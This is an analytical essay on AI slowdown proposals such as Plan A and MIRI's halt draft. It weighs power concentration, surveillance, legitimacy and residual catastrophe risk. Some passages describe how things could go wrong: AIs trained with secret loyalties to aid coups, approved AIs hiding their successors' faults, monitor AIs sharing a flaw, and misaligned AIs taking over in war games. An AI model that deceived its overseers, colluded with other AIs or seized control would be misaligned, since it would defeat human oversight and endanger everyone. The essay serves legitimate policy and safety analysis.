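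On 3 December, the companies and the administration's AI task force set deadlines for four of the main goals of the accord, which Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) calls nonbinding. The companies are to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

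The auditors could give outsiders some experience of checking frontier companies, which Plan A and most of its alternatives would need. But each company will hire its own auditor and can presumably replace one that asks awkward questions. The published goals don't limit how fast the companies may develop AI, and China isn't involved. The accord is therefore more a small step than the kind of domestic regulation Kokotajlo has in mind.

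In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much stricter proposal in Congress, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. An administration that prefers not to regulate would probably veto it, and overriding the veto would require a two-thirds vote in both houses.

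| Measure | Binding limits on development | Verification | Chinese participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | None | None; each country reports its own incidents | Yes |
| White House Accord | None | Auditors chosen by the companies | No |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Yes, if it became law | American enforcement only | No |

Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. This is close to Plan A's rule against intelligence explosions, and the United States could use the new dialogue to propose that China adopt the same ban. But if China agreed, neither country could yet check whether the other was complying. Either government could start paying for the equipment needed to check now, without the other's agreement. Kokotajlo estimates that it would cost a few billion dollars.

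## Whether a slowdown regime would concentrate power

The equipment that lets governments check each other's data centres would also give them power over everyone who depends on those data centres. Under Plan A, officials would decide who may buy AI chips, which training methods companies may use and how capable AI may become. Under MIRI's draft, they would also decide what AI researchers may study, teach and publish. The draft would let the United States and China each block any change to the rules. Other countries would need permission to get chips, so the two governments might keep this power long after the danger from AI had passed.

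A slowdown regime could concentrate power in several ways. A national leader could use the controls to become a dictator. The American and Chinese leaders could stop checking each other and rule jointly. Governments could keep using the inspection system to watch their own citizens. Even if everyone in charge behaved well, most countries would live under rules they had no vote on. No single remedy addresses all of these risks. For example, a Chinese veto makes it harder for an American president to seize power alone, but it doesn't give Brazil a vote.

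### Whether a race would be worse

Power is already unequal, but it could become far more so. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, no country earns more than a quarter of the world's GDP, and no company earns as much as 1%. Scher and colleagues expect that without an agreement, a private company, perhaps working with government agencies, will probably build superintelligence with very little public oversight. If the superintelligence obeyed its developers, one to ten people might control it. They admit that governments could abuse parts of their draft agreement, such as the tracking of researchers, but they think the present course carries a far greater risk of permanent authoritarian rule.

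Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* explains how someone could use AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. A coup normally needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse to take part. AIs loyal to a single leader could replace them. Someone could also train AIs to have a secret loyalty, or restrict access to the AIs that are best at strategy, hacking and weapons design to a few people. Forethought thinks heads of AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to try.

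Plan A's slower pace, public training records and larger number of frontier companies are meant to prevent power from becoming concentrated. When 80,000 Hours suggested that the plan might make a dictatorship more likely, Kokotajlo said that this seemed "totally false". He thinks even people who worry only about dictatorship, and not about losing control of AI, should want Plan A. He claims that it would leave power less concentrated than the other ways of building superhuman AI would, but he doesn't claim that power would be less concentrated than it is today.

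The compute shares in Plan A's scenario support him. The United States and China together hold 88% of the world's compute before the deal and 55% by 2040. That is a big improvement, although the American share alone would still be larger than any country's share of world GDP today. The decline also comes from a fictional scenario whose writers wanted power to spread out.

However, the level at which Plan A would pause AI is a problem. Forethought worries about AIs that surpass top human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power. Plan A would hold AI at about the level of top experts for years, which would give anyone planning a coup plenty of time to try. A halt that began early enough would keep AI below that level. Kokotajlo accepts that Plan S may be better than Plan A on this point.

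### If a president controls the regulator

Suppose that in the mid-2030s an American president puts a loyal friend in charge of the national AI regulator and wants AIs that will help the president stay in office after losing an election.

Training AI systems in secret would be difficult, because rival companies could read the training records under Plan A, and a Chinese inspector could block the training run under MIRI's draft.

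But the president might not need to train anything. Plan A wouldn't publish customers' conversations, including the government's, so officials could privately tell an ordinary model to draw up lists of opponents. The public training records would help, because outside experts could use them to work out beforehand whether the model was likely to refuse. If it was, the president could openly order the companies to train more obedient models. Everyone would know about the order, but it would still take effect unless someone stopped it.

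A company that refused the government's demands would risk punishment. According to CFR, Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out in late 2025 and early 2026 over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, apparently to punish it and intimidate other companies, even though the American military was using Claude in operations in Iran. This happened without any slowdown, so rejecting Plan A would not protect companies from such pressure. But Plan A would increase the pressure, because a regulator who answered to the president could revoke a company's licence to buy chips.

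Having several AI companies doesn't do much to prevent a concentration of power if one regulator controls all of them. Companies in other countries would be out of the US president's reach, and their governments would have a strong reason to object if they thought they would be targeted next. But those governments might instead decide that the matter was an American problem.

Kokotajlo said "I don't think it's enough" when asked whether transparency would stop a president who wanted to be a dictator. He regards transparency and preventing monopolies as the most important things to get right first. These measures seem to work fairly well against a company boss or anyone who needs secrecy, but they work much less well against a president who acts openly and whom Congress is unwilling to confront.

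### A president and Xi divide the world

In one of the AI Futures Project's war games, researchers had solved alignment, but people fought intensely over who would control the AIs. The American president became a dictator and made a deal with Xi Jinping to split the world between them. European governments, other powers and many Americans tried to stop this. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he thinks they mostly failed, but that he had forgotten the details.

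He described this game right after some Plan A games that had gone badly, without saying whether it was one of them. If it was, a deal between the two countries failed to prevent the dictatorship and may have contributed to it. If the game began with a race, it's an example of what Plan A is supposed to prevent. We can't infer how likely such a pact is from one game in about a hundred. But the game shows that solving alignment could still leave this problem unsolved, because an AI that faithfully follows its owner's instructions will also follow a dictator's, unless its developers gave it some reason to refuse.

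Plan A would be fairly weak against a pact between the American and Chinese leaders to rule together. Its deterrent depends on each country being willing to destroy the other's new data centres, which leaders who had made such a pact wouldn't do. With more than half of the world's compute, they could also threaten everyone else. Either leader might later betray the other, but that wouldn't protect the people they ruled in the meantime.

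A commenter in the AI Futures Project discussion thinks this problem applies to any plan that avoids concentrating power, because the people carrying it out will always prefer an otherwise identical plan that leaves them in charge. The commenter asks, for example, why China would agree to Plan A with its privacy rules when it could have Plan A without them. One of the plan's authors had already granted in that discussion that governments might switch to a more authoritarian version, but asked whether the same wasn't true of the other plans.

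The commenter's argument is useful for guessing which safeguards would last, though it is too strong, since rulers have sometimes accepted constitutions that limited them. China and the United States would each insist on seeing what the other's companies train, so both governments would defend that part of the deal. But neither needs the public to see the research, and neither gains anything from the privacy of the other's citizens. Total research transparency could therefore shrink until the two governments showed their research only to each other, which would still let them verify the deal.

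### Watching people as well as chips

Plan A's privacy rules would cover only a small part of AI use. Its strongest protection is zero data retention, which means that a company doesn't store what people ask its AI. A critic responding to the AI Futures Project reports that the plan would cap this at 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide. Another 100 million could run with a weaker, probabilistic version, and up to 100 billion with no such protection. For eight billion people, that comes to:

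| Protection | Maximum chips (H100-equivalents) | Chips per person |
|---|---|---|
| Zero data retention | 100,000 | 1 for every 80,000 people |
| Probabilistic version | 100 million | 1 for every 80 people |
| None | 100 billion | 12.5 for each person |

The table exaggerates the loss of privacy, because most of the chips in the last row would presumably run factories and robots or do research. But the critic's main complaint is about enforcement. Plan A has elaborate arrangements to keep the United States and China from leaving the deal, but nothing similar to make them respect their citizens' privacy. The author's offer to let more AI use go unrecorded would address the complaint about the caps, but a government could still ignore the rule.

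Better verification equipment would help only partly. Cankaya's design would protect Americans' data from the Chinese government, but not from their own government. The owner would also have to keep the records for a while in case an inspector asks for them, which rules out zero data retention.

Under a halt, governments would not need to read as much of what people ask AIs, at least while the models were too weak to do much dangerous research, but they would need to watch researchers more closely. Scher and colleagues suggest that American and Chinese officials interview researchers who have worked on restricted topics, track where they work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. A researcher's own government could sit in on the interviews to prevent misconduct.

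Monitoring people with AI expertise looks manageable while there are few of them to watch. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. If someone found a way to train dangerous AI on a few chips, officials would want to watch many more of these people, and perhaps their home computers. Scher and colleagues say that monitoring consumer computers is "certainly not morally desirable".

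Governments don't always give such powers back. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, with its secrecy rules for nuclear research, is still in force. The United States also used its arms export rules to restrict private work on cryptography, but it stopped in 1996. An AI agreement would be harder to relax than either, because officials could always say that the danger had not passed and that the evidence was secret.

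### Rules made by two countries

A well-run deal could still be illegitimate. About four-fifths of the world's people live outside the United States and China. Only Americans, about 4% of the world's population, could vote out a government with a seat on MIRI's proposed council.

Other countries could formally refuse to join, but their consent wouldn't mean much if they would lose their supply of AI chips and perhaps face sanctions for refusing. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that all the important chip makers are in the United States, China or "client states kept on very short leashes". This makes Plan A easier to enforce, though people in the Netherlands or Taiwan might object to being called client states.

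One defence of such a treaty is that nobody consulted these countries about the AI race either. If a company in California could kill everyone on Earth, people in Kenya have a strong interest in a treaty that stops it, even if Kenya didn't write it. This argument seems right, and it justifies acting before every country has agreed, but it doesn't justify leaving countries without a vote for decades.

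The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the natural comparison because it openly creates two classes of state. The five countries that tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 may keep their weapons, and every other member promises not to get any. In return, the others were promised access to peaceful nuclear technology and negotiations towards disarmament.

| | Nuclear treaty | MIRI's draft | Plan A |
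|---|---|---|---|
| Who may have what the others can't | Five states may keep nuclear weapons | Nobody may build superintelligence | Nobody may exceed the capability ceiling |
| Who must accept inspections | The states without nuclear weapons | All members, with lighter checks at sensitive sites | All members |
| Who can change the rules | A majority of members, but each of the five has a veto | The United States and China | Governments, by bargaining |
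| What other countries get | Peaceful nuclear technology | Chips and existing AI, under monitoring | Published research and a smaller dividend |

Both AI plans are fairer than the nuclear treaty in what they forbid, since the United States and China would have to obey the same limits as everyone else. MIRI's draft is less fair about who decides. One exception is the division that decides which research to ban. Every member country would have a representative there, though either the United States or China could veto its decisions.

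Lighter checks at sensitive sites could also divide states into two classes again. Scher and colleagues would allow less intrusive inspections of military and intelligence data centres, and acknowledge that other countries might consider this unfair. The countries with the most secret data centres would benefit most, and a leader planning a coup would probably want to work in those data centres.

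The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also suggests that promises made to the weaker side can go unfulfilled. It has probably kept the number of nuclear powers down, but the original five still have their weapons. The treaty was first set to run for 25 years, which gave the other members some leverage, but in 1995 they agreed to extend it indefinitely.

### End dates, appeals and a share of the benefits

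An expiry date would similarly force the United States and China to ask for other countries' support again. But if the whole AI agreement had an expiry date, the race could restart on that date, and companies would prepare for it.

Putting the expiry dates on the powers instead of the limits would be safer. For example, the cap on training could stay in force until members agreed to lift it, while the right to interview researchers lapsed every two years unless members renewed it. MIRI's draft does something like this with its 30-day emergency changes. Expiry dates offer only modest protection, though. In 2008, Congress gave the American government a broad power to collect foreigners' communications, with an expiry date, and then renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024.

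Other countries could also have a vote on raising the limits but not on tightening them. Raising the limits exposes every country to more danger, so every country has a claim to a say, and a deadlock would leave the stricter limits in place. The United States and China might reject this arrangement because a group of smaller countries could demand payment for its votes.

The plans mostly lack an appeals process. Under MIRI's draft, a researcher whose work was banned could ask the research division to clarify or change the limits on research, but that same division set the limits. An independent panel could hear such appeals, with the ban staying in force until it ruled so that researchers couldn't use an appeal to finish a dangerous project.

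Sharing the benefits would make the deal easier to accept. Kokotajlo also argues that capping growth and paying everyone a dividend would spread economic power more widely than letting a few companies grow as fast as they can. But governments would pay the dividend and could stop paying it. Citizens with no other income may be less willing to protest than citizens with jobs, and people in other countries would depend on the goodwill of a government they can't vote for. A legal share in the data centres for people and countries would be harder to undo than a dividend, which a new president could cancel.

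### Courts, audits and whistleblowers

Congress could limit a president's control over the regulator. For instance, it could require a court order before the regulator revoked a company's chip licence, and require the government to publish any order that changed what an AI would refuse to do. Courts already offer some protection for property. Scher and colleagues note that the American government would have to pay compensation if it seized chips for public use.

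Courts are a less reliable check when the subject is secret. In 1979 the US government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case. The Supreme Court therefore never ruled on whether a law can make privately discovered information secret from the start. Published training records would help judges see what a regulator had approved. But Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party, so these checks would restrain only one of the two main governments.

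Kokotajlo's more unusual proposal is privacy-preserving auditing. People's data would stay on their own computers. An AI auditor would look through it, answer one question the law allows, such as whether the person is a terrorist, and then delete itself. The government would learn only the answer.

Using such an auditor would be much better than letting officials read everything, but its errors would be a serious problem. Suppose there are 1,000 terrorists among 340 million Americans, and the auditor is right 99.9% of the time. It would flag 999 of the terrorists and about 340,000 innocent people, so only about one in 340 of the people it flagged would be a terrorist. Because the auditor deletes itself, those people might have no way to find out why it flagged them. It would make more sense to audit only people whom officials already had some reason to suspect, and to keep a sealed record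 that a judge could open.

A government could also change the question from "Is this person a terrorist?" to "Is this person disloyal?" Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Kokotajlo for 80,000 Hours, worried that a would-be dictator would get around the privacy protections. Kokotajlo replied that governments already collect huge amounts of data, and that he wants to limit what they do with it. He conceded that they might use the limits as an excuse to collect more, but thought this was a weak reason to reject a partial solution. He is probably right about data that governments already have, but reading everyone's messages today takes a lot of people, and AI auditors would remove that obstacle.

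Kokotajlo also hopes that honest AI advisers would help voters see through propaganda and notice when they were losing power, and he would ban AIs that are extremely good at persuasion. In Plan A's scenario, companies invent reliable lie detectors in the mid-2030s, and voters press politicians to take the test. Kokotajlo acknowledges that leaders could instead use lie detectors to find disloyal officials and never take the test themselves. He would still rather let many companies develop them than ban them, because a government might ignore the ban and build one in secret.

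Whistleblowers may be the most practical protection, since even a dictator with excellent AIs would probably need some human help at first. Scher and colleagues' draft would forbid retaliation against whistleblowers, cancel any confidentiality agreement that would silence them, and offer them and their families asylum abroad. But the protection covers only people who report violations of the agreement or activities that seriously risk human extinction. An official who discovered that inspectors were passing journalists' files to the police might not qualify. Negotiators could extend the protection to anyone who reports abuse of the inspection system, though the Chinese government would probably object.

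## The risk of catastrophe that remains under a slowdown

Keeping power out of the wrong hands wouldn't make the AI itself safe. Plan A's FAQ concedes that "even a good implementation will incur significant existential risk" (quoted in *What Is AI 2040?* by the consultant Hamamoto, 2026). Plan A's supporters think this risk is much smaller than the risk of racing, but they disagree about how much smaller. People who want a halt think the remaining risk is far larger than Plan A admits.

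### The authors' estimates

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he put the risk of total catastrophe under Plan A at about 15%. He was speaking from memory, and he added that different people give different answers.

The team's written estimates of the risk are higher. According to Hamamoto, who went through the scenario's supplements, individual team members put the chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI under Plan A at 70% to 81%, which leaves a risk of 19% to 30%. Kokotajlo may have meant something narrower, since some takeovers might leave people alive. But total catastrophe should also include other disasters, such as a nuclear war, which would raise the figure. The written range is probably the better guide to what the team thinks.

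Eli Lifland, one of the authors, compared the plans in more detail. His figures assume that the United States attempts each plan from early 2029, and they cover good and bad attempts alike:

| Plan | AI takeover | Great future | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, verified slowdown | 28% | 42% | 30% |
| B, with physical attacks on China's AI programme | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| C, with domestic regulation | 55% | 25% | 20% |
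| C, without it | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| D, race | 75% | 10% | 15% |

The last column is 100% minus the other two. It presumably includes dictatorships as well as futures that are merely disappointing. Under Plan A, Lifland puts the chance that people keep control of AI at nearly three in four, but the chance of a great future at less than half.

He gives no such figures for Plan S. Scher and colleagues don't estimate the risk left under MIRI's halt either, and argue only that it would be safer than racing. The risk would be hard to estimate because a halt has no planned end. It might be small over the first ten years, but over 50 years it would depend on what people did afterwards.

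The chance that Plan A works is different from the chance that governments adopt it. Kokotajlo recalled the authors' estimates of adoption as 5% to 20%, but the written range in Hamamoto is 3% to 15%. All five authors who gave estimates considered Plan D the most likely path, at between 25% (Lifland) and 50% (Larsen). Kokotajlo has since changed his own estimate for Plan A, as he discussed with Lawfare.

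### What an unlikely deal is worth

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 60% without a deal and 15% with one. A deal would then lower the risk by 45 percentage points. But if there is only a 5% chance that governments will make one, the overall risk today is about 58%, compared with 60% if no deal were possible. If the chance of a deal is 20%, the overall risk is 51%.

The same calculation with Lifland's figures shows how much depends on what would happen otherwise:

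| Comparison | Risk without the deal | Risk with it | Points saved by a deal | If a deal is 5% likely | If a deal is 20% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 60% | 15% | 45 | 2.3 | 9 |
| Lifland, Plan A instead of Plan D | 75% | 28% | 47 | 2.4 | 9.4 |
| Lifland, Plan A instead of Plan C with regulation | 55% | 28% | 27 | 1.4 | 5.4 |

Two points is a meaningful gain, even for such an elaborate plan. In the illustration, making a deal one percentage point more likely lowers the overall risk by 0.45 points. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, that would save about 36 million lives on average.

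By Lifland's figures, moving from Plan D to Plan C through domestic regulation would lower the risk by 20 percentage points without any help from China. Campaigning for an international deal that never happens could therefore still be worthwhile if it led to domestic rules, but less so if it distracted people from them.

The calculation assumes that a deal is equally likely however dangerous AI turns out to be, which is probably wrong. Governments are more likely to sign after a frightening incident, and such incidents are more common if AI is hard to control. Deals would then tend to happen where they were most needed, and would reduce the risk by more than 45 percentage points. But a deal made during a crisis might come too late to reduce the risk to 15%.

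### How regulators could approve a dangerous AI

Kokotajlo thinks that once governments have adopted Plan A, the most likely way for it to fail is that regulators let a company build or release an AI they wrongly believe is safe. He told 80,000 Hours that any plan to build superintelligence carries some risk of this.

Under Plan A, companies have to convince regulators with a safety case, a structured argument that a system won't cause a disaster. In the early years, they would mostly argue that the AI couldn't do much harm even if it tried, because other AIs were monitoring it and experts had failed to get past the monitors. By about 2035, this kind of argument starts to become insufficient, and companies would have to argue that the AI doesn't want to do harm, which is much harder to show.

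Kokotajlo nevertheless worries most about the early years, because regulators would still be learning and scientists would have had little time to study the published research. The AIs would be weaker then and might do less damage themselves, but a mistake could still cause damage years later. An AI that regulators approved in 2031 could help train its successors, and it might pass on its faults or hide theirs.

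Regulators would have help from rival companies, which could read the same training records. Kokotajlo compares the process to a court case with a lawyer on each side. But the rivals would presumably want to use similar methods, so they might keep quiet about a danger that affected all of them.

Regulators would also have to be right many times. Suppose that 30 companies each submit two new AIs a year for five years, which makes 300 decisions. If each decision has a one-in-1,000 chance of leading to a catastrophe, and the chances are independent, the total risk is

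1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 26%

To keep the total risk below 5%, regulators could make a fatal mistake only about once in 6,000 decisions. This calculation probably overstates the number of separate risks, because the companies would publish their methods and copy each other. If one training method is safe, dozens of AIs that use it may be safe too. But if everyone misses the same flaw, the AIs that are supposed to monitor each other could all have it.

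A critic responding to the AI Futures Project objects that a dangerous method might also stay legal even if experts correctly judged it dangerous, because bargaining power would decide disputes between governments.

If regulators approve a misaligned AI, the scenario's fallback is to make deals with it. People might, for example, offer an AI something it wants in return for admitting that its goals differ from theirs. A review called *Plan A by AI 2040* agrees that this is worth trying but considers the authors overconfident. It questions whether the AIs of 2035 would keep their word, and whether they would have enough continuity for a promise to mean anything. In the scenario, reliable lie detectors for AIs don't arrive until 2037, so for about two years people would have to trust what the AIs say. Those two years come at the start of the long pause, when the AIs have just reached the level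 of top experts.

### Collapse, covert projects and unsolved alignment

Kokotajlo ranks the collapse of the deal second, while Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, ranks it first. They may not disagree much, because collapse can be the most common failure without causing the most catastrophes. If the deal collapsed after eight years of shared research, countries might still handle the next race better than they would have in 2029.

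Kokotajlo's 15% is hard to reconcile with the Plan A team's estimate that a deal has a 50% chance of ending or badly weakening within ten years. Even if nothing else went wrong, the chance of catastrophe after such a decline could be no higher than 30% for the total risk to be 15%. Yet Kokotajlo puts the risk of takeover in an ordinary race at 90%, according to Hamamoto. He may think that most declines would be mild, or that a few years of slowdown would make a later race far safer. He may also have meant the 15% to cover only deals that last. Lifland's 28% is easier to reconcile with a 50% chance of decline, since it allows a risk of up to 56% afterwards, compared with his 75% for an ordinary race.

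Plan A's proponents aren't entirely consistent about how bad a collapse would be. *Plan A by AI 2040* quotes a passage of the scenario warning that a race after a breakdown would be "much faster and more dangerous than if we'd never done Plan A". Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the world would be no worse off than without the deal, and perhaps somewhat better off, because people would understand AI better. The statements are consistent if the warning describes what happens when nobody destroys the new data centres. If so, much of the risk depends on whether governments would really destroy them.

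Covert projects seem to account for a smaller part of the total risk. The team estimates a roughly 10% chance that one reaches the level of top experts undetected before 2040, and not every such project would end in catastrophe. Kokotajlo doesn't say where he would rank this danger after the first two.

Alignment might also stay unsolved. Plan A lets governments extend the pause for as long as they need, so this wouldn't be a catastrophe in itself. It would become one if governments ran out of patience before alignment was solved, if the deal ended before then, or if they wrongly believed they had solved it. The last case would be the hardest to recover from, because in the scenario people hand so much over to AIs around 2040 that they could no longer shut everything down.

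A slowdown is expected to help because it would allow far more safety research. In the supplement that Hamamoto summarises, Plan D allows 200 researcher-years of safety work and Plan A allows a million. The compute available for this work rises from 500,000 H100s running for a year to the equivalent of 100 billion. Lifland thinks these increases would lower the risk of takeover from 75% to 28%. This seems a fairly cautious view of what research can achieve, but a sceptic could reply that a million researcher-years won't help if nobody can tell which results are right.

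Kokotajlo is optimistic about alignment only if governments carry out Plan A "really well". He doesn't expect them to, so overall he thinks people won't solve the problem in time.

### War games that began with a deal

The closest thing to a test of Plan A is a set of about ten war games in which the AI Futures Project told players that the United States and China had informally agreed to something like the plan. The players still had to work out the terms and decide whether to go through with the deal.

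These games went much better on average than those that began with a race. But in about two of them, according to Kokotajlo's interview with 80,000 Hours, players restricted compute without any insight into how it was used. Each time, little alignment research got done before a new administration lifted the limits, and misaligned AIs took over.

The disaster required both the lack of research and the decision to lift the limits. If the limits had lasted, the lack of research might not have mattered for a long time. If researchers had used the time well, the new administration might have inherited much safer AIs. Critics of a halt can therefore blame the lack of research, while its supporters can blame the decision to lift the limits.

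Governments would probably find a compute limit the easiest kind of deal to agree on, because it is simple to write down and fairly simple to check. Kokotajlo, by contrast, considers total research transparency the least likely part of his plan. The version of Plan A that governments are most likely to sign may therefore be close to the version that failed in these games.

We can't estimate from ten games how often a deal would fail. Even if each game were a fair sample of the future, two failures in ten would be compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. The games aren't fair samples, because the person playing the AIs decides whether the AIs are misaligned.

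### Why supporters of a halt expect worse odds

Many supporters of a halt would put the risk under Plan A far above 15% or even 30%. One commenter in the AI Futures Project discussion thread gives a 98% chance of extinction or loss of control if the major AI companies keep advancing roughly as they have so far. The commenter thinks complicated regulation that lets the research continue would hardly lower this figure. They say they only skimmed Plan A, so their estimate mostly reflects their view of letting companies continue at all, rather than of the plan's details.

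A more specific reason for the gap is that the paper's estimates depend on regulators recognising which expert-level AIs are honest, and people at MIRI expect regulators to get this wrong. Anyone who thinks there is a 60% chance of a fatal mistake at that step has to put the total risk at 60% or more, however well the rest of the plan works.

A halt is risky mainly because it could end badly. Suppose that a race has a 75% chance of ending in takeover, as Lifland thinks, and that a halt is safe unless it collapses into a race. If the chance of collapse is 50%, the risk under the halt is about 38%. That is higher than Lifland's 28% for Plan A but much lower than 60%. So the two camps could agree about how fragile a halt is and still prefer different plans, because they disagree about how dangerous Plan A's AIs would be.

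By Lifland's figures, the halt would be safer than Plan A if its chance of collapsing were below about 37%. This comparison is rough because it leaves out what happens when a successful halt ends and assumes that a race after years of halt would be no safer than one today.

### Why these numbers are only judgments

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that there is no scientific way to work out the odds of AI killing everyone. A person's "p(doom)", their probability of an AI catastrophe, is a best guess. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so there is no record from which to calculate a rate, as there is for car crashes.

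Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in his precise figures, but he is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B, C and D. That distinction seems reasonable. If the true risk under Plan A were twice his estimate, it would be 56%, still well below his 75% for a race but no longer below his estimates for Plan B or Plan C with regulation.

The authors agree much more about Plan A than about the alternatives. Hamamoto reports that their estimates of the risk of takeover in a race run from 45% (Greenblatt) to 90% (Kokotajlo), while their estimates for Plan A span only 11 percentage points. So Plan A would lower the risk by at least 60 points in Kokotajlo's view, but by at most 26 in Greenblatt's.

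The estimates differ even more for Plan C. Larsen and Kokotajlo put the risk of takeover at roughly 70%, Lifland and Dean at about half, Halstead at about a third and Greenblatt at about 20%. Greenblatt's figure is close to the lowest that any of them gives for Plan A. The two figures may rest on different assumptions about how well governments carry out each plan. But if they are comparable, Plan A would hardly reduce the risk of takeover in Greenblatt's view, and his reasons for preferring it would have to be mostly about war and the concentration of power.

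The Plan A estimates all fall between 19% and 30%, but this agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks. The people who made the estimates designed the plan together, discussed the same models and played many of the same games. The same range would be more convincing if it came from six people who had never met and had made their estimates separately.

### Who would accept a 15% risk

Kokotajlo's comparison of a 15% risk with Russian roulette is nearly exact, since a revolver with one bullet in six chambers fires 17% of the time. Spread over ten years, a 15% risk is about 1.6% a year. If the catastrophe killed everyone, that would be twice the rate at which people now die from all other causes.

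Whether a 15% risk of catastrophe is acceptable depends first on the alternative. For someone who expects a race to end in catastrophe 60% of the time, 15% is a huge improvement. Someone who puts the risk from a race at only 5% wouldn't accept 15%, but they would probably also put Plan A's risk well below 15%. Comparing the two plans makes sense only if both estimates come from the same person.

Whether a 15% risk is acceptable also depends on who you are. A seriously ill 80-year-old might accept it for a good chance of a cure, while a parent might not accept it on behalf of a child. Most people in the world would have no vote on the decision. Kokotajlo doesn't claim that 15% is acceptable in itself, and says he would welcome anything more cautious that would work.

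At the end of the pause, governments could face a choice between going ahead with superintelligence and waiting longer. Suppose that in 2040 they believe going ahead has a 15% chance of ending in catastrophe. Another year of research would lower that risk by a tenth, or 1.5 points. But there is also a 5% chance each year that the deal will collapse into a race with a 60% risk of catastrophe, which is 45 points higher. Waiting a year would therefore add about 2.3 points of risk and remove only 1.5.

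With these numbers, waiting makes sense only if the yearly chance that the deal will collapse is below about 3.3%. Rough estimates based on past treaties and on the Plan A team's own forecast run from 2.6% to 6.7%, so they don't settle whether to wait. A government that trusted the deal to last would have a good reason to wait, but one that expected to lose the next election to opponents of the deal would have a reason to go ahead. If it was wrong about the election, it would have exposed everyone else to the risk unnecessarily.
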